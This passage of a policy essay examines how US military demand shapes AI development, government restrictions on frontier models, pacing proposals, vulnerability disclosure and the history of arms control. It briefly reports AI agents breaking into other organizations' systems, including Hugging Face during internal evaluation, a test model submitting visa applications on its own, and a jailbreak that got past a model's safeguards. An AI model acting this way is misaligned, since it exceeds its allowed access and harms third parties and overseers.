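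War can also use up the money for AI. In June 2026 the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, mostly for defence. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, complains that none of it was set aside for the AI software that the president had just told agencies to adopt. Lackey admits he has an interest, since he works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands. These commands usually buy AI software from the same accounts as training and maintenance, and the war with Iran, which officials cite as proof of AI's value, had drained those accounts.

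Some commanders are cautious about AI because hitting their own troops, civilians or the wrong target can ruin a mission, which is a better reason for caution than bureaucracy. In May 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Florida that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI to deliver lethal force. He could imagine AI choosing targets, but only if people were confident it would direct violence where they intended. The command's senior enlisted leader, Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman, talked mainly about using AI for administrative work. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told AP that the public underestimates commanders' caution.

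Her centre also found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to direct artillery as efficiently as the best American unit of recent times, with 2,000 fewer people. Officers who reject unreliable systems may be the first to ask for reliable ones, so their caution could lead developers to test their systems more thoroughly without reducing the military's demand for AI.

Congress has tried to make the Pentagon plan further ahead. In the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, it required the department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast progress towards AGI, propose a policy for adopting and controlling it, and recommend safeguards that keep people in charge of decisions (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). It must also assess how America's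 adversaries are pursuing AGI.

The committee could slow the Pentagon down by finding that advanced systems aren't ready, or speed it up by finding that China is ahead. It may do neither. It has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months, so it might hold three or four meetings before its report is due on 31 January 2027. By the end of June there was no public sign that it existed. In March Senator Jim Banks had asked the Pentagon for a briefing on its plans.

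The same act orders the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, but gives it until June 2027 to do so and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy calls for new models to be in use within 30 days of release. The Pentagon could therefore adopt and replace several generations of models before it finishes the first required assessments. The requirement also leaves out systems with fewer than 500 users a year, although a powerful hacking tool might have only a few dozen.

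Most of these obstacles slow the use of AI in war but have little effect on when companies train their models, because companies don't wait for military orders. The obstacles could also disappear when they are most needed. Steckler expects an all-out war with a country such as China to remove most of them, though new factories would still take time to build.

### Are claims of a race lowering military safety standards?

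Slow testing protects people only if it remains strict. Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an AI arms race is being used to discard safety standards that the American military and nuclear industry built over decades. They are concerned with risk thresholds (how much danger a society will accept before someone has to act), which differ from the capability thresholds that developers set for their models.

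Their main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr suggested that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in everyday life. He thought engineers should estimate the danger and democratic institutions should decide how much to allow. Starr did this work during the nuclear arms race, so rivalry with a dangerous opponent doesn't have to mean lower standards.

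Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", which means taking terms from safety engineering and giving them weaker meanings. An engineer who calls a targeting system safe should be able to state its purpose, how it can fail and how often it will fail. Testing whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests can't establish any of this. Khlaaf and Myers West add that unreliable AI would give adversaries new weaknesses to exploit, so lower standards could weaken America's position against China.

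Later events partly support them. Hegseth's strategy ranked slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. In May 2026 Owen West, who runs the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, listed testing and evaluation among the barriers to new technology that his unit was "knocking down". Michael said that the directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". He wanted the rules to distinguish between levels of risk, and gave the reasonable example of a space-based interceptor with about 90 seconds to hit a Chinese missile. But a rule is a weaker limit if officials rewrite it whenever the threat changes. Steckler wants faster adoption but also warns against gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity, since soldiers won't use systems they don't trust.

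None of this shows that a particular weapon entered service with a higher accepted risk than an earlier one would have. Khlaaf and Myers West rely mostly on the arguments companies and officials make, not on accident rates or test results. They also doubt that AI has had much definable success in military use. That doubt is harder to maintain after the Iran campaign, though a count of targets struck doesn't show how many mistakes were made.

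Their argument also shifts blame toward AI companies and their allies, which they think are the main source of pressure for lower standards. They think this pressure damages military safety engineering, among other things. If they are right, the armed forces contain some of the best-established resistance to careless deployment, even while their leaders demand speed.

### Would a state-run project race less?

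If companies cause most of the racing, a government could try to stop it by taking over their most advanced work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted and supported a government-led American project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that private laboratories couldn't protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and that a secure lead would give America time to spend on safety. Managers of a single project could also delay a model without losing customers to an American competitor.

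Keeping a model secret inside a government building would also make it much harder to copy. Michael accuses Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. They can do this because anyone can buy access to the stronger model.

Opponents reply that Beijing would regard such a project as a weapons programme and respond with its own. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk for a given μ depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so greater enmity can offset the benefit of having fewer teams. With μ at 0.8, merging five companies into two national projects cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to zero if enmity stays at 0.4, but leaves it at 60% if enmity rises to 1. Going from five teams to two makes the race safer only if enmity stays below two and a half times its original level.

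Nobody knows how much racing would increase if governments ran AI development, but companies that compete for customers have less to fear from one another than governments that expect to be conquered. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival might also attack a government's project before it succeeded. The American and Soviet nuclear programmes were both state-run, and they still raced each other. State control didn't even end competition within America, where the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to compete with the one at Los Alamos.

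The 2026 infrastructure plan would add a government builder alongside the existing companies without merging any of their projects. A Pentagon that trained its own frontier models would increase the number of teams and probably the enmity between them, and its current leaders reward speed. The case that state control would reduce theft is stronger than the case that it would reduce racing. State control could reduce racing if the government closed or combined the rival projects, put an agency with a strong interest in safety in charge, and found a way to reassure China. Without all three, it would more likely turn a commercial race into a military one.

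### Where military demand leads and where it follows

Frontier models have usually reached the armed forces after companies built them for other customers. For instance, US Central Command used Claude through the Maven targeting system in the Iran campaign (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). This is not the case for software that only an armed force would order. The table gives a judgement for each capability, based mostly on American evidence.

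| Capability | Main source of demand | What would probably happen without military interest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack agents that hide, copy themselves and disable targets | Military | Most lawful demand would vanish, though criminals would still want them | High |
| Targeting software and autonomous weapons | Military | Development would largely stop, while civilian image recognition and drones kept improving | High |
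| Surveillance | Military, police and commercial | Police forces and data brokers would still pay for much of it | Medium |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Commercial first, then military | Models would still acquire the skill as they got better at programming, but fewer specialists would adapt them for attack | Medium |
| Influence operations | Mostly commercial and political | Advertisers and campaigns would still want persuasive AI | Low |
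| General frontier models and automated AI research | Commercial | Companies would continue at nearly the same pace, unless they lost much of their political help | Medium |
| Biological design | Scientific and commercial | Very little would change | Medium |

Hacking is the hardest capability to attribute to either commercial or military demand, because companies and spy agencies both want it. A developer improves a model's programming to win business customers, which also makes the model better at finding security flaws. A spy agency then has a reason to pay for stealth, access to foreign networks and engineers who can adapt the model. Developers would do almost all the same programming work without the agency, so the underlying capability would keep spreading even if nobody built a military version.

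The judgement on general models could change quickly. If Congress pays for the Pentagon's data centres and the Pentagon uses them to train its own frontier models, officials will be able to start a large training run because of their beliefs about China, even if no company expects to profit from it.

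## What military interest means for agreements between developers and their government

If American developers agreed to slow down, someone would have to check that they all complied. The US government is the obvious choice because it can demand records, punish violations and keep secrets, but some of its agencies want the capabilities that the agreement would delay.

### One government, three roles

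Suppose a developer finds that its next model can break into well-defended networks. A regulator would want the company to hold the model back until its safeguards worked. The NSA would want to use it immediately, and officials who worry about China would want to keep it out of foreign hands. The government can satisfy all of them by keeping the model from the public, giving it to its own agencies and letting the company develop the next one. We should therefore expect the government to prefer limiting access to models over limiting their development.

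The roles also overlap within single offices. The NSA helps set the classified threshold for "covered" models while asking for access to all of them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, negotiates with developers as a customer and runs the board that can waive the Pentagon's testing rules. Since October 2026 he has also been responsible for how developers report security failures to the government.

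There is a case for this arrangement, because the people who best understand how a model could attack a network often attack networks as part of their job. But they may see the results differently from a regulator. If a jailbreak gets a model to write exploits, a regulator would consider it a fault, while a military hacking unit might want to use it.

### Restricting access without stopping development

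Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, on 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later. Gold (2026) reports in CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found what it said was a way round those safeguards that gave users Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic called the jailbreak simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses.

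On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, explains that the letter was based on the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can require the same kind of licence as sending it abroad. The order therefore covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order did not require a general shutdown.

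*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the models were unavailable for 18 days. American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back on 27 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls three days later. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, Anthropic promised around that time to add filters against harmful hacking requests, give the government access to models before release, and share information about jailbreaks and misuse.

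The government can evidently act fast when it considers a model dangerous, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it told Anthropic to stop training a successor. As a side effect, the bar may have slowed research a little, since foreign staff lost access to the company's best models.

Officials similarly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a few partners they approved. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default". The August review of new models for biological and hacking risks exempts open models, so a criminal could still download a dangerous one if a developer published it.

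| Measure | Who may lose access | What happens to development | What US agencies can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign nationals under the order, and all customers in practice | It can continue | Both models, as far as the order is concerned |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Anyone the government has not approved | It can continue | The new model, if approved |
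| August review | Users of a closed model that fails | It can continue | Existing models, and possibly the one that failed |
| Pause in training | Nobody | It slows or stops | Existing models, but better ones arrive later |

Limits on access can keep a hacking tool from criminals while defenders repair their systems, but they offer much less protection against a model that escapes its developer's control. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were under evaluation inside the company, so a ban on foreign customers would have made no difference. A pause in training, by contrast, would delay the next tool for the NSA and the Pentagon without taking away any they already have.

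### The calls for pacing in September 2026

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI, alone or by agreement. Support for it grew over the summer as OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked into other organizations' systems. By mid-August, more than 1,300 AI workers had called for the country to slow development, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), another reprint of the New York Times article that described the NSA's tests of Mythos. Some people inside the administration responded by asking, "What about China?"

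In early September Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had just left Anthropic, accused the company and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His post drew more than 150 million views. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

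Michael had already dismissed Coxon's warning at a defence industry conference on 10 September. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg, quotes him calling such fears a "doom loop". He thought the free market, industry collaboration and engagement with the government could reduce the harms. He also said the Pentagon needed to use AI software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way".

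The market gives developers some reason to be careful, since few businesses will buy an agent that attacks its owner. But it gives them less reason to protect anyone who isn't a customer. The break-in would have harmed Hugging Face whether or not it was a customer of OpenAI.

Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026) reports that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Politico the United States must not lose the AI race. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that a runaway AI could harm the Pentagon's systems like anyone else's. He said the department could assess such risks very well but had so far avoided that responsibility.

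Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave the most direct answer on 23 September, hours before President Xi was due in the United States. MeriTalk reports that he acknowledged the technology had risks but called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach. He wanted the Pentagon to use the commercial lead of American companies. President Trump rejected the concerns, calling opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy".

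### Is a slowdown "unilateral disarmament"?

Stanley argues that the United States is safer because it is ahead, and that China would not slow down just because America did, so an American slowdown would give away the lead without removing the danger. Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and helps lead its new AI task force, made much the same point in October. He said in an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that no "magical kill switch" would stop adversaries from advancing.

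This is a serious objection to a long American pause with no conditions. On the day Stanley spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place. If Congress passed it and China kept developing AI, the United States would lose some of its lead, though perhaps less than a month for every month of the pause. If Chinese companies owed a third of their progress to distilling American models, and a six-month American pause left them nothing new to copy, they would close about four months of the gap. Officials who believe Chinese companies rely heavily on copying should therefore expect an American slowdown to reduce the lead by less.

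The objection applies less well to the other proposals. Sanders also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause, and Amodei sought international cooperation, neither of which would be unilateral. Amodei's outside evaluators would not have to delay anything unless they found a problem. Stanley's criticism applies most to his proposal for the industry to coordinate its pace, because American companies could slow down together while Chinese ones caught up.

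"Disarmament" is also a misleading word for postponing the model after Mythos. The former official who used it in August was talking about ending the use of Mythos itself, which would have taken a tool away from the NSA. Postponing the next model is more like what Fermi and Rabi recommended when they advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, which would have left America with its atomic bombs.

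Officials who call every slowdown "unilateral disarmament" assume that only one side would take part, which rules out negotiation. They could make a stronger case against a conditional agreement. China might cheat without being caught, American companies might lose staff and investment during the talks, and a president who had promised a pause might find it politically hard to end it after China broke its word. These objections concern the terms of an agreement, so negotiators could try to meet them.

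### A voluntary accord and a task force

Trump rejected calls for more regulation, but on 29 September he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general and does not imply a system far more capable than people.

Under the accord, companies agreed to use independent auditors to assess whether their systems work as intended. They would also try to stop their tools from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Their executives promised to meet regularly to agree on best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The pledge on hacking also doesn't cover an agent that breaks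 into a foreign network on a military customer's command, because that agent is working as its designers intended.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Michael, Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

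Michael leads the Super Intelligence Force's committee on reporting and response. He is to develop ways for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, will lead a study of the risks. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. But its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

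In an interview that The Information published on 19 October, Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He cited the June case as proof that the administration would act. By his account, Anthropic refused to withdraw a model that the government knew someone had jailbroken, and was under export controls within two hours. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department as another option.

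The threat was credible because the government had just carried it out. But "cooperation" could mean reporting an escaped agent or accepting the Pentagon's contract terms, and refusing the first deserves a different penalty from refusing the second. Under export controls, a developer would lose foreign sales and its foreign staff's work would be disrupted, but American agencies could still use its models, so the controls suit a government that wants obedient suppliers better than one that wants slower development.

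Michael also questioned the motives of companies that ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous before a rival does it. Such a request can be self-serving if the company already leads, but it can also be sincere. Each competitor may want a rule for everyone even though none would follow it alone, as the minimum-safety example from the race models showed.

The administration has since added some detail to the accord. Its officials met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the White House announced. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for checking that its models do not enter other systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and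 an independent committee of each company's board "will aim" to review compliance by then.

These are real deadlines, and outsiders can easily see whether a company has hired an auditor. They will have a harder time telling whether the auditor found anything, since the announcement does not mention publishing results. The announced milestones also did not include a limit on the pace of development or on what the government may do with the models.

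### How the government decides whether to reveal a software flaw

American agencies have for years faced a smaller version of this conflict whenever they find an unknown flaw in widely used software. They use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose the flaw or keep it secret, where an "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome.

The White House published the current rules in November 2017. An agency that finds a new flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends whether to disclose it. The secretariat tells the other agencies, and any that object can take the case to a review board. Ten departments and agencies sit on the board, including the Commerce and Treasury departments, the Pentagon and the CIA. They weigh the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations against how many people use the product, how much damage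 an attacker could do and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. The board votes if its members cannot agree, and it reconsiders each flaw it keeps secret at least once a year.

The hard case is EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Nakashima and Timberg (2017) reported in the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years. Former officials told them that the intelligence it produced was extraordinary, but that staff had worried about what would happen if the tool got loose.

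A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained NSA tools and began publishing some in 2016. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017, and a month later the group published one of the tools, EternalBlue. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and health service trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

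Critics of the NSA concluded that it should have told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier. People would have had more time to install the patch, and newer versions of Windows would have included it. But earlier disclosure would not have protected everyone, since many organizations had still not installed the patch when WannaCry struck, 59 days after its release. The NSA would also have lost a valuable source of intelligence. The clearest lesson is that an agency weighing the benefits of keeping a flaw secret also has to count the chance that someone will steal it.

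This precedent is useful for AI because it gives civilian departments a formal say in what an intelligence agency does with a dangerous discovery. It also has weaknesses that AI would make worse. The NSA runs the secretariat and is probably among the agencies with the most to lose from disclosure. The rules allow exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with companies or foreign partners, so a secrecy clause in an AI contract might prevent the board from reviewing flaws found with that company's model. The public also learns little about the results. The director of national intelligence reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, but did not report how many they withheld.

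The number of flaws may be the biggest problem. If a model found 1,000 serious flaws in a month, officials from ten agencies could not debate each one. They could instead reverse the burden of proof, requiring an agency to disclose every flaw within, say, 90 days unless it persuaded the board to keep a particular one secret.

A similar board could decide who gets early access to a model that finds flaws. It might have given CISA access to Mythos as early as the NSA. In one respect, sharing a model is easier than disclosing a flaw, because the NSA can keep using the model after a water company gets it. The agency would still lose some targets as defenders repaired their systems, so it would have reason to argue for delay.

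### Evaluators, contracts and laws

The most direct remedy is to give the job of judging models to people who don't want to use them. The Commerce Department already has a centre for testing AI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). But Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear political interference with its findings.

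The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic alone allowed spending of up to $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's budget. A government that spends so much more on using models than on checking them will tend to learn about their uses before their risks.

The Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated reactors. Critics argued that it was too close to the industry to regulate it properly, and Congress broke it up in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian safety, and another agency took over weapons and research. An AI evaluator could be kept separate from the NSA in the same way and still borrow its specialists. The NSA would advise on how to test a model's hacking skill, but the evaluator would decide whether the model was safe enough and publish whatever did not have to be secret.

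Private evaluators can help, and Amodei and Altman have promoted them. But AI companies can limit what evaluators see or stop using them, as the Associated Press notes. The accord's auditors could face the same problem. Financial auditors faced it until 2002, when accounting scandals led Congress to create a board to inspect them. Clayton knows that system well because he chaired the agency that oversees it. Kupor has suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify their claims. That would be an improvement if the officials had the staff to do it.

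The Pentagon could also write safety conditions into its contracts, such as requiring suppliers to disclose test results, error rates and known ways of bypassing safeguards, and to keep records that investigators could use after an accident. Commanders would benefit from these conditions too. The Pentagon could also count its 30-day deadline for adopting a new model from the day the model passes an independent test, so that a developer would gain nothing with the military by rushing the tests.

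Contracts can be quicker to change than laws, but that includes their safety terms, which a hurried official or Michael's Barrier Removal Board can waive. A supplier that insists on its own limits also risks what happened to Anthropic. The Pentagon spends too little on frontier models for its contracts to govern the whole industry.

A developer that discovers a jailbreak has to decide whether to report it to a committee led by an official who has threatened export controls and cites a jailbreak as the reason they were used before. Aviation offers a better model. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly, unless an accident or crime is involved. AI developers could similarly report near misses to an evaluator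 that can neither punish them nor buy from them. They should still report serious harm, such as a break-in at another company, to law enforcement.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force will also advise on rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors can punish a company after its model has done damage, but they cannot set the tests the model should pass beforehand.

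A statute could do that, and it would also protect developers from arbitrary orders. After the June bar, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). In September, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries asked Congress to act immediately on a law that would create a review procedure and require human judgement over autonomous systems.

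Such a law would do little about military interest if it exempted the military. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An American law could keep operations secret and still require the Pentagon to meet a minimum testing standard, with inspectors who report to Congress. The Pentagon would probably resist, but Congress controls its budget and has already required it to assess its AI models.

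### What developers may promise one another

Developers could avoid some of these problems by agreeing on limits among themselves, so that neither the Pentagon nor any other customer could turn to a less careful rival. However, American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on, and good intentions are a weak defense.

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that jointly postpone better products can look like a cartel, and some have used safety or research as a cover. In 1969 the Justice Department accused America's main carmakers of using a cooperative research arrangement to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

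Two Supreme Court cases are even closer to the problem. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was harmful. Developers who argued that competition was making AI unsafe would face the same objection. In 1990 the court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. AI companies that jointly refused to sell to the Pentagon might have a better case because they would not be asking for money, but they would still be competitors boycotting a government customer.

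The law usually allows narrower cooperation, such as developing common tests and sharing information about security threats. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun work on a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, which carries much less legal risk than an agreement on release dates. A company can also slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, and hope that others follow.

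An agreement between companies on the pace of development would be legally safer with the government's help. The companies could ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, though a favourable answer would not stop private lawsuits. Trump's signature on the accord does not protect them either, because a president cannot suspend the antitrust laws by approving an agreement. Congress could pass a narrow exemption for safety limits that an independent body had reviewed.

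The Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Companies that keep to the approved terms have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used the law this way during the Covid-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could coordinate. It could do the same for developers that wanted to pause together, but the president would first have to decide that a pause served national defence, and in 2026 his officials believed the opposite.

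## What military interest means for agreements between states

Even if the president let American developers agree on a pause, their agreement wouldn't bind competitors in China. Binding those competitors would take a deal between governments, whose armed forces may want the capabilities the deal would limit.

A common hypothesis is that states give up only the weapons their armed forces value little. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies this hypothesis to AI. Chemical and biological weapons were unreliable and hard to control, so states lost little by giving them up. Nuclear weapons deter enemies well but earn almost no money. AI could provide both military power and profit, so the incentives to keep developing it should be stronger than for any weapon states have limited before. If military value alone determined which limits states accept, governments could agree to very little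 beyond not using AI to design pathogens.

### When arms control succeeds

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) examined attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to modern treaties. They agree that military value matters most, but they weigh it against a weapon's "horribleness", which includes needless suffering, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting a political or military balance. A state wants to keep a weapon for itself and to stop its enemies from using it, so it may accept a limit on a useful weapon if it fears the enemy's version enough.

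The limit also has to work in practice, which Scharre and Lamberth say is easier when the line between permitted and forbidden is clear, armed forces can respect it in battle, each side can see what the other is doing, and only a few countries have to agree. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives nearly the same conditions and adds that states generally rely on reciprocity to enforce agreements.

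The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently meets most of these conditions. It draws a clear line, and armies lose little because they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Before the Second World War, governments tried to set rules that allowed the bombing of military targets but protected civilians. Those rules failed because factories and railway stations stood in the middle of cities and bombs were very inaccurate. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans tend to last longer than rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances.

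Whether an agreement is legally binding appears to make little difference to whether states obey it. The United States and the Soviet Union refrained from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any treaty, while states at war have broken binding treaties. The main restraint in wartime is fear that the enemy will respond in kind.

This account's weak point is that military value is hard to judge in advance. A weapon can look useless mainly because states stopped using it. Scharre and Lamberth themselves note that gas would still be useful in battle, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks.

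One case shows how a government can deal with people who lose from a limit on weapons. Japan's rulers largely gave up guns after 1603, when a long period of civil war ended. They moved the gunsmiths to one city, allowed almost no orders except the government's, and from 1609 paid the gunsmiths a salary whether or not they made anything. Gun production stayed tiny for about 250 years. But the rulers controlled the whole market and faced no serious foreign enemy until American warships arrived in 1853. Japan then had only antiquated cannons to meet them.

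### Chemical weapons

In 1899 European powers agreed not to use projectiles that spread poison gas. In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry it towards French lines, where it injured or killed about 6,000 soldiers. Germany argued that this was legal because it had not used projectiles. Both sides later used huge quantities of gas, but it killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

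In 1925, states banned the use of chemical weapons in war. All the major powers still had stocks in the Second World War, but they hardly used them against enemies who could retaliate with their own. Scharre and Lamberth think commanders had learned that gas would bring retaliation without winning the war. Japan did use gas against China, which had none, and Syria's government later used it on civilians who had no protection.

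Armed forces saw little value in using poison gas against an equal opponent, but more in using it against people who had no defence. AI hacking tools could follow the same pattern. As the United States and China repair their networks, both militaries should find it easier to accept a limit on cyberattacks against each other, while poorly defended countries remain tempting targets.

A small part of an army can want a weapon much more than the army as a whole does. General Amos Fries, who ran the US Chemical Warfare Service after the First World War, thought gas was as sporting a weapon as the machine gun. His service lobbied against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, along with veterans' groups and the chemical industry, and the Senate did not approve it until December 1974. Hegseth's proposed Autonomous Warfare Command could oppose limits on AI weapons in the same way.

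The chemical industry later came to support a ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned the production and stockpiling of chemical weapons and allowed international inspectors into ordinary chemical plants. American manufacturers helped negotiators design inspections that would protect trade secrets, and they supported ratification in 1997. By then they had little interest in making weapons, and the treaty restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out. AI developers have much more to lose from a limit on their main product, but some might also support one if they could help design the inspections and keep their access to foreign markets.

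### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. The weapons might have been useful, since American trials in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas. But germs acted slowly and depended on the weather, and America already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. Biological weapons would also have given poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States, so it stood to gain if nobody had them.

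The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some ability to attack with germs, but Defense Secretary Melvin Laird supported giving up biological weapons. The armed forces kept their nuclear and chemical weapons and their defensive research. The government turned part of the main biological weapons laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, into a cancer research centre.

In 1972 states agreed to ban biological weapons, but the treaty did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old sites in 1991.

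The two superpowers had the same kind of weapon but valued it differently, so the hypothesis can't predict an agreement from one army's views. Nixon's decision was still safe for the United States, because nuclear weapons deterred a Soviet germ attack whether or not the Soviet Union kept its word. The American military would similarly give up little under a ban on using AI to design pathogens. Agreeing to stop improving hacking tools, and trusting the other side to stop too, would be riskier because no other weapon can search a foreign network or test one's own.

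### Nuclear tests

Armed forces value nuclear weapons highly, so governments that wanted to limit testing had to bargain with their own commanders and scientists. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Joint Chiefs made their support conditional on four safeguards: an active programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better ways of detecting Soviet violations. President Kennedy accepted them, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

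The bargain worked, but the concessions removed much of the treaty's limit on the arms race. Although the treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, the United States carried out more nuclear tests after signing it than before.

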